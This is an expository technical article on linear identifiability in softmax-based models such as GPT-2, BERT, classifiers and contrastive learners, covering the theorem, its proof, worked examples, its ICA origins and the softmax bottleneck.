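# Linear Identifiability of the Representations Learned by Language Models, Classifiers and Contrastive Models

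## What it means for two models to have the same representation

A neural network converts each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, called its representation of the input, before it produces an answer. Two networks that do the same job rarely have the same numbers, even where their answers agree. Linear identifiability describes how much the numbers can differ between models that score each possible output by an inner product of two vectors. Most language models, many image classifiers and several methods that learn from unlabelled images work this way. Under certain conditions, if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map, which is a combination of rotating, reflecting, stretching and shearing that another linear map can undo.

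The result matters for any attempt to learn something general by studying one model's representations. Suppose a researcher finds that English and French sentences fall on opposite sides of a plane in a model's representation space. This separation could come from the task, in which case every equally good model would share it, or from chance in one training run. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) also gives a practical motivation. If training always leads to the same representation, nobody needs to repeat an expensive run to get a reliable one.

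### From a sentence to a probability

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* runs GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on the phrase "Alice is my aunt, so my mother is her". The phrase has ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the phrase x, GPT-2 computes a vector of 768 numbers just before its final scoring step. This vector is the embedding, f(x), and its length is the representation dimension, d. (Engineers often use "embedding" for a model's input vectors, but the identifiability literature uses it for this final vector.) GPT-2 also has a vector of 768 numbers, the unembedding g(y), for each token y in its vocabulary. The number of possible outputs, K, is the vocabulary size, 50,257.

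The inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, gives a score for token y. This score is the logit. The softmax function then converts the K logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all K outputs y′.

In a made-up model with two dimensions and three words, let the embedding of the phrase be (2, 1), and let the unembeddings be (1, 1) for "sister", (1, 0) for "mother" and (−1, 1) for "table". The logits are then 3, 2 and −1, and the softmax gives "sister" a probability of about 0.72, "mother" 0.27 and "table" 0.01.

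Roeder and colleagues showed that several other kinds of model also reduce to the formula above, with different choices of x and y. In an image classifier, x is a picture and g(y) is a column of weights belonging to the class y. In BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, x is a text with some words removed and y is a missing word. Contrastive predictive coding, a contrastive method, cuts images into patches and trains the model to pick the patch that belongs with a given context from a set that also contains distractors. There is no fixed list of outputs, so g is a neural network that computes a vector for each candidate patch.

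Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(y | x) over the outputs in the data. Suppose people continue a certain phrase with "sister" 70% of the time and "mother" 30%. A model that gives those same probabilities has a cross-entropy of 0.61 on this phrase (with natural logarithms). A more confident model that gives 90% and 10% has a cross-entropy of 0.76, because its −log p(y | x) is large whenever the phrase continues with "mother". The difference, 0.15, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. In general, the KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so cross-entropy is lowest when the model's distribution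 equals the data's.

We might expect two separately trained models to give the same probabilities if both have the capacity to match the data's distribution and both reach the lowest possible loss. As Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) point out in *All or None*, both models then match the same distribution, and so match each other. The assumption that both reach this optimum is an idealisation. For example, a softmax model gives some probability to every string of tokens, because an exponential is never zero, so it cannot match the data exactly on strings that no one would ever write.

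### Why comparing weights fails

A statistical model is identifiable if two parameter settings θ and θ′ produce the same distribution only when θ = θ′. For example, a coin's chance of heads is identifiable, because coins with different chances of heads behave differently over enough tosses. If we instead write the chance of heads as a product a × b, the parameters a and b are not identifiable. The settings (0.5, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.5) both give a 0.4 chance of heads, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

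Two neural networks can compute the same function with different weights. For example, a hidden layer with two neurons can have the joint output w₁σ(u₁·x) + w₂σ(u₂·x), where u₁ and u₂ are the incoming weights, w₁ and w₂ the outgoing ones and σ a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping u₁ with u₂ and w₁ with w₂ changes the list of weights but only reorders the terms of the sum, so the network computes the same function. A layer of ten neurons allows 3,628,800 such reorderings, and real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons. As Roeder and colleagues note, it is therefore hopeless to require that two models have equal weights.

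They therefore compared the functions f and g instead of the weights. Two networks that differ only by swapped neurons send every input to the same vector, so they have the same f and no longer count as different. Networks with different architectures can also be compared. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) observe in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* that f and g may have any number of hidden layers in either model. Only d and K need to match for the basic theorem to apply.

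### The ambiguity that no model escapes

Even the functions are not quite identifiable. Choose any invertible d × d matrix A. Replace every embedding f(x) by A f(x), and every unembedding g(y) by A⁻ᵀ g(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A (invert the matrix, then exchange its rows and columns). Each logit is then

(A f(x))ᵀ (A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)ᵀ g(y),

because Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancel. No logit changes, so no probability changes, for any input.

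In the two-dimensional model above, let A have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). The embedding (2, 1) becomes (4, 3), and the rest follows:

| Word | Old unembedding | New unembedding | Logit, old and new | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sister | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0.72 |
| mother | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0.27 |
| table | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.01 |

The angle between the vectors for "sister" and "mother" has changed from 45 degrees to 90. Someone who used this angle to measure how closely a model relates the two words would reach different conclusions about two models that give the same outputs for every input. The problem also arises within a single trained model. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a model's last-layer vector is determined only up to an invertible linear map, so angles in that space, including whether two vectors are perpendicular, depend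 on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This freedom can also be useful. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a choice of A that puts embeddings and unembeddings in one shared space, where the ordinary inner product is meant to reflect meaning.

Adding a fixed vector c to every unembedding also leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, because it changes all the logits for an input by the same amount, f(x)·c, which cancels in the softmax. The theorems therefore concern differences between unembeddings. They fix one reference output, the pivot y₀, and use the shifted unembedding g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀), in which c cancels. Adding a fixed vector t to every embedding changes the logit of y by t·g(y), which varies from output to output and so does not cancel in the softmax. If a model adds a separate constant, a bias, to each logit, the biases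 can absorb this change. Roeder and colleagues put such models into the same form by appending a 1 to the embedding and the bias to the unembedding.

Identifiability therefore has to mean something weaker than equality. We first specify which changes to a model to ignore. Ignoring them must define an equivalence relation, so that if model 1 is equivalent to model 2 and model 2 to model 3, then model 1 is equivalent to model 3. A model is identifiable up to that relation if equal distributions imply equivalent parameters, or in this case equivalent functions f and g. All the models equivalent to a given one make up its equivalence class. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, treat this class as a single object and hold that a good measure of similarity between representations should ignore exactly those changes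 that don't affect the output distribution.

Whether two models have the same representation depends on which transformations we ignore, and that choice determines what we can claim about the representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lays out the usual options. If we ignore only rotations, reflections and shifts, then lengths, distances and angles are all facts about the representation. If we also ignore uniform changes of scale, angles are still facts about it but lengths are not. If we ignore every invertible linear map, angles are lost too, and what remains are facts such as whether points lie on a common line and how many dimensions a set of vectors spans. Yao and colleagues argue that we have to ignore at least some transformations, because a quantity that can change while the model's function stays the same describes the parameters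 rather than the model. This argument is hard to reject at the last layer, where it means ignoring all invertible linear maps, since output probabilities alone can at best determine the representation up to such a map.

Marconato and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture could favour some members of an equivalence class over others, which would make real models more alike than their probabilities alone require. That would be an additional fact about training that one would have to establish separately.

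The linear identifiability theorem shows that only linear changes of this kind preserve the probabilities, provided that the embeddings and the shifted unembeddings each span all d dimensions. This is much less obvious than the fact that every such change preserves them, because f is highly nonlinear, and another network might bend the embedding space into a different shape and still produce the same probabilities. Two models could then give the same probabilities while a plane separated English from French sentences in one model's embedding space but not in the other's. The theorem rules this out. When f(x) = A f′(x), a linear classifier with weights w on the first model gives the score w·f(x) = (Aᵀw)·f′(x), so a classifier with weights Aᵀw gives the same score on the second.

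### Where the question came from

The question grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), a signal-processing method that tries to recover separate sources from recordings that mix them, such as several voices picked up by several microphones. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that the sources are identifiable under fairly mild assumptions when the mixing is linear. They are not identifiable when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, because for any two recorded signals one can construct a function of both that is statistically independent of the first. If independence is the only clue, any recorded signal could therefore be a source. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used time as a further clue. They assumed that the sources' statistics, such as their variance, change from one stretch of a recording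 to the next. They cut the recording into segments and analysed an ordinary softmax classifier, a neural network trained to predict which segment each data point came from. They proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its last hidden layer equals a simple function of each source (something like its square or absolute value) up to an invertible linear map and a constant shift. Ordinary linear ICA could then undo the linear map.

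In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) replaced time with any additional observed variable that influences the sources, such as the signal's own past or a class label. They trained a network to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs with the auxiliary variable shuffled. When the sources have sufficiently complicated distributions, the linear ambiguity disappears, leaving only a separate distortion of each source. The linear ambiguity returns for simpler distributions, namely exponential families of low order.

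Roeder and colleagues took that last case as their closest precedent, but they made no assumption about what generated the data and did not require that the input be recoverable from its representation. They compared two trained models with each other instead of comparing a model with the hidden sources of the data, which let them cover GPT-2, BERT and contrastive image models in one short proof. In doing so, they gave up ICA's original goal of recovering those sources. Two models that agree up to a linear map may still both fail to match the sources, and showing that they do match takes further assumptions.

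## The linear identifiability theorem and its proof

Take two models that assign probabilities to the same K outputs and have the same representation dimension d. One has the embedding f and the unembedding g, the other f′ and g′. Suppose that the model (f, g) meets the diversity condition. Its embeddings f(x) must span all d dimensions as x ranges over the inputs that can occur in the data, and its shifted unembeddings g₀(y) must span all d dimensions too. (Vectors span d dimensions if every vector with d entries is a weighted sum of some of them.) In the form that Nielsen and colleagues give in their 2026 paper, the theorem is that

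p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input x and output y

if and only if some invertible d × d matrix A satisfies

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y) for every x and y.

Both models use the same pivot. The "if" direction is the calculation in the previous section, where Aᵀ and A⁻ᵀ cancelled in every logit. The "only if" direction needs a proof, and it rests on four premises that later sections test:

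- Both models choose among the same outputs.
- Both models have the same d.
- Their probabilities are exactly equal on the data's support, which is the set of inputs that can occur in the data.
- At least one of the two models meets the diversity condition.

Nielsen and colleagues assume that the two models give equal probabilities on every input, but the proof handles each input separately, so equality on the support is enough to give f = A f′ there. The result doesn't constrain the embeddings of other inputs, so two language models that agree on every English sentence may have unrelated embeddings for random strings of symbols.

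### Why the embeddings differ only by a linear map

Fix an input x and let Z(x) be the sum in the denominator of the softmax. Taking logarithms gives

log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x).

The normalising constant Z(x) depends on the input but not on the output, so it cancels when we subtract the same expression for the pivot y₀:

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g(y) − f(x)·g(y₀) = f(x)·g₀(y).

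The left side contains only probabilities, so it is the same for both models. Therefore

f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y) for every x and y. (1)

For a single output, equation (1) is one constraint on the d entries of f(x), which leaves f(x) largely undetermined. With d suitable outputs there are enough constraints. By the diversity condition, some outputs y₁, …, y_d have linearly independent shifted unembeddings, meaning that none of these vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Let L be the d × d matrix with the columns g₀(y₁), …, g₀(y_d), and let L′ be the matrix with the second model's shifted unembeddings for the same outputs. Together, the d equations are

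Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

L is invertible because its columns are linearly independent, so

f(x) = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ f′(x).

This is the relation in the theorem, with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ. Neither L nor L′ depends on x, so A is the same for every input.

The proof is short because the embedding is a linear function of quantities determined by the model's probabilities. Let r(x) be the vector of the d log ratios log [p(y_i | x) / p(y₀ | x)]. Then Lᵀ f(x) = r(x), and so f(x) = L⁻ᵀ r(x). However many nonlinear layers a network has, its embedding depends on the input only through r(x). Two models with the same probabilities have the same r(x), so their embeddings differ only in the fixed matrix L⁻ᵀ that multiplies it.

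The logarithms also explain why the probabilities have to match exactly. Suppose one model gives some output a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion. The models' cross-entropies are almost the same unless that output is common in the data, but their log ratios differ by 6.9.

### Why A is invertible, and what happens to the unembeddings

So far the proof has used only half of the diversity condition, the part about the first model's unembeddings. To show that A is invertible, choose d inputs x₁, …, x_d whose embeddings f(x₁), …, f(x_d) are linearly independent, which the diversity condition allows. Let N be the matrix with these embeddings as columns, and N′ the matrix with the second model's embeddings of the same inputs. Since f(x) = A f′(x) for each of them,

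N = A N′.

The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its columns span, and the rank of a product is at most the rank of either factor. N has rank d, so A and N′ must both have rank d. A is therefore invertible, and the second model's embeddings span all d dimensions. Rearranging A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ gives L′ᵀ = Lᵀ A. This is a product of two invertible matrices, so the second model's shifted unembeddings also span all d dimensions.

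Thus, if one model satisfies the diversity condition, so does every model of the same width that has the same probabilities. A researcher can check the condition on a language model with public weights, and the theorem then covers any model of that width that matches its probabilities, including one with private weights.

For the unembeddings, put f(x) = A f′(x) into equation (1). Because (A f′(x))·g₀(y) = f′(x)·(Aᵀ g₀(y)), the result is

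f′(x)·(Aᵀ g₀(y) − g₀′(y)) = 0 for every x.

The vector in brackets is perpendicular to every embedding of the second model. These embeddings span all d dimensions, so the vector must be zero. Therefore Aᵀ g₀(y) = g₀′(y), or equivalently g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), which completes the proof.

Nielsen and colleagues reach this result with a longer proof that keeps track of the unshifted unembeddings. They fix the output and compare inputs, so the normalising constants no longer cancel. These constants contribute a vector b that is the same for every output, which gives g(y) = A⁻ᵀ g′(y) + b. Subtracting the pivot's unembedding removes b. They also prove that A does not depend on the choice of pivot or of the d outputs. If two matrices A₁ and A₂ both satisfied f = A f′, then (A₁ − A₂) f′(x) would be zero for every x. Since the vectors f′(x) span all d dimensions, A₁ and A₂ must be equal.

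### An example with two dimensions and three outputs

Let d = 2 and K = 3, with output 1 as the pivot. For some input x, the first model has f(x) = (1, 2) and the second has f′(x) = (0.5, 1.5).

| Output | g(y) | g′(y) | Logit, first model | Logit, second model | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 0.24 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 | 0.67 |

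The unembeddings alone determine A. The pivot's unembedding is (0, 0) in both models, so shifting changes nothing. L has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes it the identity matrix, and L′ has the columns (2, 0) and (1, 1). The formula A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ then reduces to A = L′ᵀ, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Applying it to the second model's embedding gives

A f′(x) = (2 × 0.5 + 0 × 1.5, 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5) = (1, 2),

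which is f(x).

The same matrix must work for every other input on which the models agree. If the second model represents another input as (1, −1), the first must represent it as A(1, −1) = (2, 0), and both models then have the logits 0, 2 and 0. The first model meets the diversity condition with these two inputs because its representations, (1, 2) and (2, 0), are linearly independent. The second model's representations, (0.5, 1.5) and (1, −1), are also linearly independent, as the rank argument requires.

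If output 2 is the pivot instead, the columns of L are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), the columns of L′ are (−2, 0) and (−1, 1), and L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ is still the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1).

### One matrix instead of two

Roeder and colleagues proved a theorem in 2020 with the same core argument but a different conclusion. They called two models linearly equivalent if f′ = A f and g′ = B g for some invertible matrices A and B, which need not be related. They also assumed that the matrix of unembedding differences is invertible in both models, whereas the later proof derives this for the second model.

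If A and B are unconnected, models with different output distributions can count as equivalent. Suppose we double all the embeddings and unembeddings of the first model in the example. The new model is equivalent to the old one under Roeder and colleagues' definition, with A and B both equal to twice the identity matrix. But every logit is four times as large, and the probability of output 3 for the input x rises from 0.67 to 0.98. The requirement B = A⁻ᵀ excludes such pairs, which is why Nielsen and colleagues can write "if and only if".

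The relation is too strict in another respect. Adding the vector (1, 1) to all three unembeddings of the first model turns them into (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2) without changing any probabilities. But no matrix B can map the old unembedding (0, 0) to (1, 1), so g′ = B g is false. The proof for g in Roeder and colleagues' appendix goes wrong where it deletes the first row and column of a matrix, because the deleted column contained such a constant shift. Stating the result for shifted unembeddings fixes this. The proof for f is unaffected, and most uses of the theorem rely only on f.

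In the version published at ICML in 2021, Roeder and colleagues keep the two-matrix definition and the same proof for f, but are more careful about where the theorem applies. They warn that the requirement on the number of outputs may be restrictive for classifiers with few classes, and they call it "an interesting curiosity" that the result covers supervised learning. Their aim was to study models that learn representations for use in other tasks.

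### Which models have this form

The theorem applies to any model that has the softmax form and satisfies the premises. For the kinds of model named in the previous section, the inputs, outputs and two functions are as follows.

| Model | Input x | Embedding f(x) | Output y | Unembedding g(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style language model | The tokens so far | The network's last vector | The next token | That token's row in the final weight matrix |
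| BERT | A text with tokens removed, and one removed position | The network's vector at that position | The missing token | That token's entry in a lookup table |
| Supervised classifier | A picture | The vector before the final layer | A class | That class's column of weights |
| Contrastive predictive coding | The image patches so far | A summary of those patches, times a matrix | A later patch | A network's vector for that patch |

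BERT needs the position of the missing word in its input because a text may have several missing words. Roeder and colleagues explain that BERT approximates the joint probability of all the missing tokens by a product with one factor per token. The theorem applies to each factor, which is an ordinary softmax.

In contrastive predictive coding, the score of a patch is the exponential of zᵀWc, where c summarises the patches so far, z is the vector for the candidate patch and W is a trained matrix. We can include W in either function, setting f(x) = Wc and g(y) = z, or f(x) = c and g(y) = Wᵀz. If W is square and invertible, the two choices are linearly equivalent, with A = W, so splitting the score differently doesn't affect anything the theorem guarantees.

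A model that adds a bias to each logit can be written in the form described above by appending a 1 to its embedding, which gives d + 1 dimensions. Since the last entry of both models' embeddings is always 1, the matrix relating them must preserve that entry, so the original embeddings satisfy f(x) = A f′(x) + t for some fixed vector t. Whether the theorem covers such models depends on how the diversity condition is stated. Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 paper required the differences f(x) − f(x₀) from a reference input x₀ to span the space. No model in this extended form can meet that requirement, because the constant 1 cancels in the differences. Their 2026 version requires only that the embeddings themselves span the space, which a model with biases can satisfy.

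Some models use one network for both f and g. Roeder and colleagues' example is deep metric learning, which trains a network to place pictures of the same thing close together. If the same pictures can occur both as inputs and as candidates, differences between embeddings are also differences between unembeddings, so A and A⁻ᵀ must act identically on them. These differences span the space, so A = A⁻ᵀ, which makes A a rotation or reflection rather than an arbitrary invertible matrix. The differences between embeddings therefore have the same lengths and angles in both models, which is not true of language models in general.

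The theorem does not cover word2vec, an influential 2013 method for learning word vectors. Word2vec uses inner products, but Roeder and colleagues note that it applies a further nonlinear function to the score, so its probabilities are not a softmax of inner products.

### When the list of candidates changes

A language model chooses from the same vocabulary every time. A contrastive model chooses from a candidate set S that contains the right answer and some randomly drawn distractors, and its probability is

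p(y | x, S) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over the candidates y′ in S.

The denominator now depends on S as well as on x, but it is still the same for all candidates in one set. It therefore cancels when we compare two candidates y_A and y_B from the same set, which gives

f(x)·(g(y_A) − g(y_B)) = f′(x)·(g′(y_A) − g′(y_B)).

To continue the proof, we need d pairs of candidates whose differences are linearly independent. The pairs need not share a pivot or come from the same set, because each pair gives its own equation. Roeder and colleagues assume that we can find such pairs "for any given x" by drawing candidate sets repeatedly.

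Read literally, this assumption is too weak because it allows different pairs for different inputs. Each choice of pairs gives its own L and L′, and so possibly its own A. If A could differ between inputs, the theorem would be trivial, since for any two nonzero vectors, some invertible matrix maps one to the other. The proof needs one set of d pairs that is available for every input.

Otherwise, linear identifiability can fail. Suppose a model matches photographs to captions, but the candidate sets for dog photographs contain only dog captions and those for cat photographs only cat captions. A second model halves the embeddings of all cat photographs and doubles the unembeddings of all cat captions. The logits within each candidate set stay the same, so the two models give equal probabilities. But f = f′ on dogs and f = 2f′ on cats, so if the embeddings of each group of photographs span all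 d dimensions, no single matrix A satisfies f = Af′ on both. No candidate set contains both dog and cat captions, so the probabilities don't fix the scale of one group's embeddings relative to the other's.

In contrastive predictive coding, the candidates come from the images in a randomly drawn training batch. If the batches are drawn from the whole dataset, any two patches can appear together as distractors for any context. A training scheme that always picked distractors similar to the right answer would need a separate check.

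### The parallel theorem for energy-based models

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a closely related theorem at about the same time. Diederik Kingma is an author of both papers. Their models run in the opposite direction from a classifier: given a label or some other variable y, they assign a probability density to each possible input x, such as an image. The density is

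p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y),

where Z(y) is the integral of the numerator over all possible inputs. Models of this type are called energy-based, and the energy here is the inner product f(x)·g(y). A low energy means a high density.

The proof again takes logarithms and compares d + 1 values of y, but Z(y) depends on y and so does not cancel. It leaves constants that are the same for every x, so f(x) = A f′(x) + c for a fixed vector c. The proof can't remove c, because adding c to every f(x) multiplies both the numerator and Z(y) by exp(−c·g(y)), which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Language models normalise over outputs instead, so their unembeddings can shift in this way but their embeddings can't.

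Khemakhem and colleagues also require d + 1 values of y whose differences g(y) − g(y⁰) form an invertible matrix, which matches the diversity condition for unembeddings. Their condition on f is different. They require f to be differentiable and its Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which the entries of f(x) change with the entries of x, to have the largest possible rank. They use this only to show that A has high enough rank. Roeder and colleagues point out in the published version of their paper that such a condition makes sense only for continuous variables, such as pixels. Because tokens are discrete, a proof for language models has to use the span of the embeddings instead.

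Khemakhem and colleagues obtained results that Roeder and colleagues did not attempt. They proved that a fully connected network meets the Jacobian condition almost everywhere if it has leaky ReLU activations (functions made of two straight pieces), full-rank weight matrices, and layer widths that either never increase or never decrease. They also found two ways to reduce the ambiguity in f from any invertible matrix to a reordering and rescaling of its individual entries.

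One way is to require the entries of f(x) to be non-negative and the embeddings to fill the whole non-negative region. Any remaining matrix must then map this region exactly onto itself. The matrix from the example above, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), fails to do this because it sends the direction (1, 0) to (2, 1) and keeps (0, 1) in place, which squeezes the quadrant into a narrower wedge. Only matrices that reorder the axes and scale each one by a positive factor map the region onto itself.

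The other way is to add the square of each entry of f as a feature. If an entry of f were a mixture of two entries of f′, say f′₁ + f′₂, its square would contain the product f′₁f′₂, which no weighted sum of single entries and their squares can produce. This method needs 2d + 1 suitable values of y and an f that reaches every point of the d-dimensional space. Ordinary language models use neither method at their last layer, so the output probabilities don't determine their individual coordinates.

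Khemakhem and colleagues tested the prediction by training models on small image datasets from 20 random starting points. Representations agreed more across runs for their models than for energy-based models without y, both with and without a fitted linear map. They also trained on eight classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 and used the learned features to tell the remaining two classes apart. Their model reached 64% accuracy, compared with 52% for the model without y. They attribute the gain to identifiability, but their model also received y during training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of identifiability.

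## When the conditions hold: number of outputs, rank and the softmax bottleneck

The proof needs d outputs, besides the pivot, whose shifted unembeddings are linearly independent. The pivot's own shifted unembedding is zero, so a model with K outputs can meet the diversity condition only if K is at least d + 1. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, so it has about 65 times the minimum number of outputs. Later language models have a few thousand dimensions and tens of thousands of tokens, so they also exceed the minimum. The other half of the condition, that the embeddings span d dimensions, needs only d suitable inputs, and far more than d texts are available.

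Many image classifiers have too few classes for their shifted unembeddings to span the embedding space. For example, a network that sorts pictures into 10 classes has only nine nonzero shifted unembeddings, which span at most 9 dimensions. If its embedding f(x) has 512 dimensions, at least 503 of them are perpendicular to all the shifted unembeddings. A second network could use the embedding f(x) + n(x), where n is any function with values in those perpendicular dimensions, and give the same probabilities for every picture. If n(x) records the brightness of the top left pixel, a linear classifier can read that brightness from the second network's embedding but may be unable to read it from the first's. Only the part of the embedding that affects the probabilities is still comparable, as the next section explains. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a network with 512 dimensions can meet the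 condition and one with 2,048 cannot, and both widths are common.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, restate the unembedding half of the condition in a form that is easy to check. The covariance matrix of the unembeddings, taken over the outputs that occur in the data, must have no zero eigenvalue. If it had one, v·g(y) would be the same for every output in some direction v, so moving an embedding along v would change no probability. They add that d labels can be enough, but at least d + 1 are needed. When d = 2, for example, two unembeddings always lie on a line, so their covariance matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

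### Random initialisation and trained weights

Having enough outputs makes diversity possible but doesn't guarantee it, since 50,257 unembeddings could all lie in one plane. Roeder and colleagues argue that this practically never happens. With d = 2 and three outputs, the condition on the unembeddings fails only if all three lie on one line, and three points drawn from a Gaussian distribution have zero probability of doing so. In higher dimensions, the condition fails only if the determinant of the matrix L is zero. The determinant is a polynomial in the weights, and the set of weights that make it zero has zero volume. Roeder and colleagues extend the argument from initial weights to trained models, which result from "iterative weight updates".

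The extension is less secure, because training can pull a whole region of starting points towards a set with no volume. If the data favour unembeddings on a line, gradient descent moves them closer to the line at every step, but after any finite number of steps they will typically still be slightly off it. The condition then holds, but L is nearly singular, so the matrix L⁻ᵀ in the proof can multiply a small difference between two models' log ratios by a very large factor. Two models whose probabilities differ by a rounding error could therefore have quite different embeddings in the direction in which the unembeddings barely vary.

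The argument also does not cover the embeddings. If the last layer ends in rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs, a random initialisation has a positive probability of producing a unit whose input is negative for every example in the data. That unit's coordinate is then always zero. It is safer to compute the two ranks and the smallest eigenvalues of a trained model than to assume them.

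### The softmax bottleneck

The second demanding premise is that the two models have the same output distribution. The usual justification is that both models can express the data's distribution and reach the lowest possible loss. Whether they can express it depends on d.

Let R be the matrix with one row for each input, one column for each output, and the data's log ratio log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] as its entries. Equation (1) of the previous section says that a model matches the data exactly when

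R = F G₀ᵀ,

where the rows of F are the embeddings and the rows of G₀ are the shifted unembeddings. Both matrices have d columns, so their product has rank at most d. If the rank of R is greater than d, no network can match the data, however many layers it has before the last one. If the rank of R is at most d, R can be factored in this way, and a flexible enough network can produce the rows of F.

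Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved an equivalent statement in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* and gave the limit its name. At the time, most language models were recurrent networks with a few hundred dimensions. Since R has K columns and the pivot's column is zero, its rank is at most K − 1, so K − 1 dimensions are enough for any distribution without zero probabilities. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a model with that many dimensions would need about 2.5 billion weights in the last layer alone.

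The bottleneck also limits which models the identifiability theorem covers. If a model meets the diversity condition, F and G₀ both have rank d, and so does their product. So a diverse model that matches the data must have d equal to the rank of R. A narrower model cannot match the data, and a wider one that does must leave some dimensions unused, so it fails the diversity condition. The 10-class classifier is too wide, because its R has rank at most 9.

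Roeder and colleagues designed their simulation so that both premises held. They used 18 classes and d = 2, and took the labels from a trained network with the same two-dimensional bottleneck as the models they tested. People don't choose the width of a real model to match the process that generated its data.

### How many dimensions text requires

Yang and colleagues conjectured that R has a very high rank for natural language, perhaps close to the size of the vocabulary. They argued that next-word probabilities depend on context in too many ways for the rank to be low. For example, "Korea" often follows "North" in an article on international politics but rarely does in a textbook on American history. They could not prove the conjecture, because nobody has access to the true distribution of text, but they built a model that is not subject to the rank limit. This model, a mixture of softmaxes,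 computes several softmax distributions for each context and averages them. It lowered the best published perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) on two standard benchmarks by up to 3.6 points. The logarithm of an average is not an inner product, so the linear identifiability theorem does not apply to such a model.

More recent evidence points the other way. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) studies Pythia, a family of language models whose training corpus is public. Izzo counted which tokens followed each of about 84,000 contexts from the corpus, and how often. He then fitted a free vector of 2,560 numbers to each context and each token, with no network constraining them, so that their softmax matched the counts as closely as possible. The fit was far closer than that of any trained Pythia model, including the largest,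 which has 12 billion parameters. For this sample, then, the width of the last layer explains little of the models' error.

Izzo notes that the models made about 300 billion predictions in training, so the whole corpus could need a much higher rank. The free context vectors also contain about 215 million adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit to 84,000 distributions less surprising.

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, give an exact count for one type of distribution. Suppose that in each context k tokens are equally likely and all others are impossible, and that the set of k tokens may be any set. If K is at least 2k + 2 and at least d + 1, a softmax model can represent every collection of such distributions if and only if d ≥ 2k. Two idealisations come with the theorem:

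- The network may produce any embedding it likes for each context.
- "Represent" means that the probabilities approach the target as all logits are multiplied by an ever larger factor β.

For k = 1 the construction fits in a plane. Each token has its own number t and the unembedding (t, t²), which places all tokens on a parabola. The embedding β(2s, −1) selects the token with t = s. It gives each token the logit β(2st − t²), which is −β(t − s)² plus a constant that cancels in the softmax. This logit is highest at t = s, and the probability of that token approaches 1 as β grows. To select k tokens, the single square is replaced by a product of k such squares, one for each token, and their total probability approaches 1 as β grows. The product is a polynomial of degree 2k in t, so the construction uses the 2k coordinates t, t², …, t²ᵏ.

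An example with k = 2 and d = 2 shows why fewer dimensions fail. Suppose the unembeddings of four tokens form a square. The diagonals share a midpoint and a logit is a linear function of the unembedding, so the average logit of the two tokens on one diagonal equals that of the two on the other. The two tokens on one diagonal therefore can't both score higher than the two on the other.

Four dimensions are enough to make any two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens equally likely and the rest negligibly likely, and its 768 dimensions are enough to do this for any 384 tokens. These figures assume embeddings of unlimited precision. Zucchet and colleagues also prove a result that allows small errors in the network's embeddings. If d is at least a constant times k log(K/k) and the errors are small enough, a model with random unembeddings stays within a chosen KL divergence of every target. The permitted error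 shrinks as k grows. This result does not show that so many dimensions are necessary.

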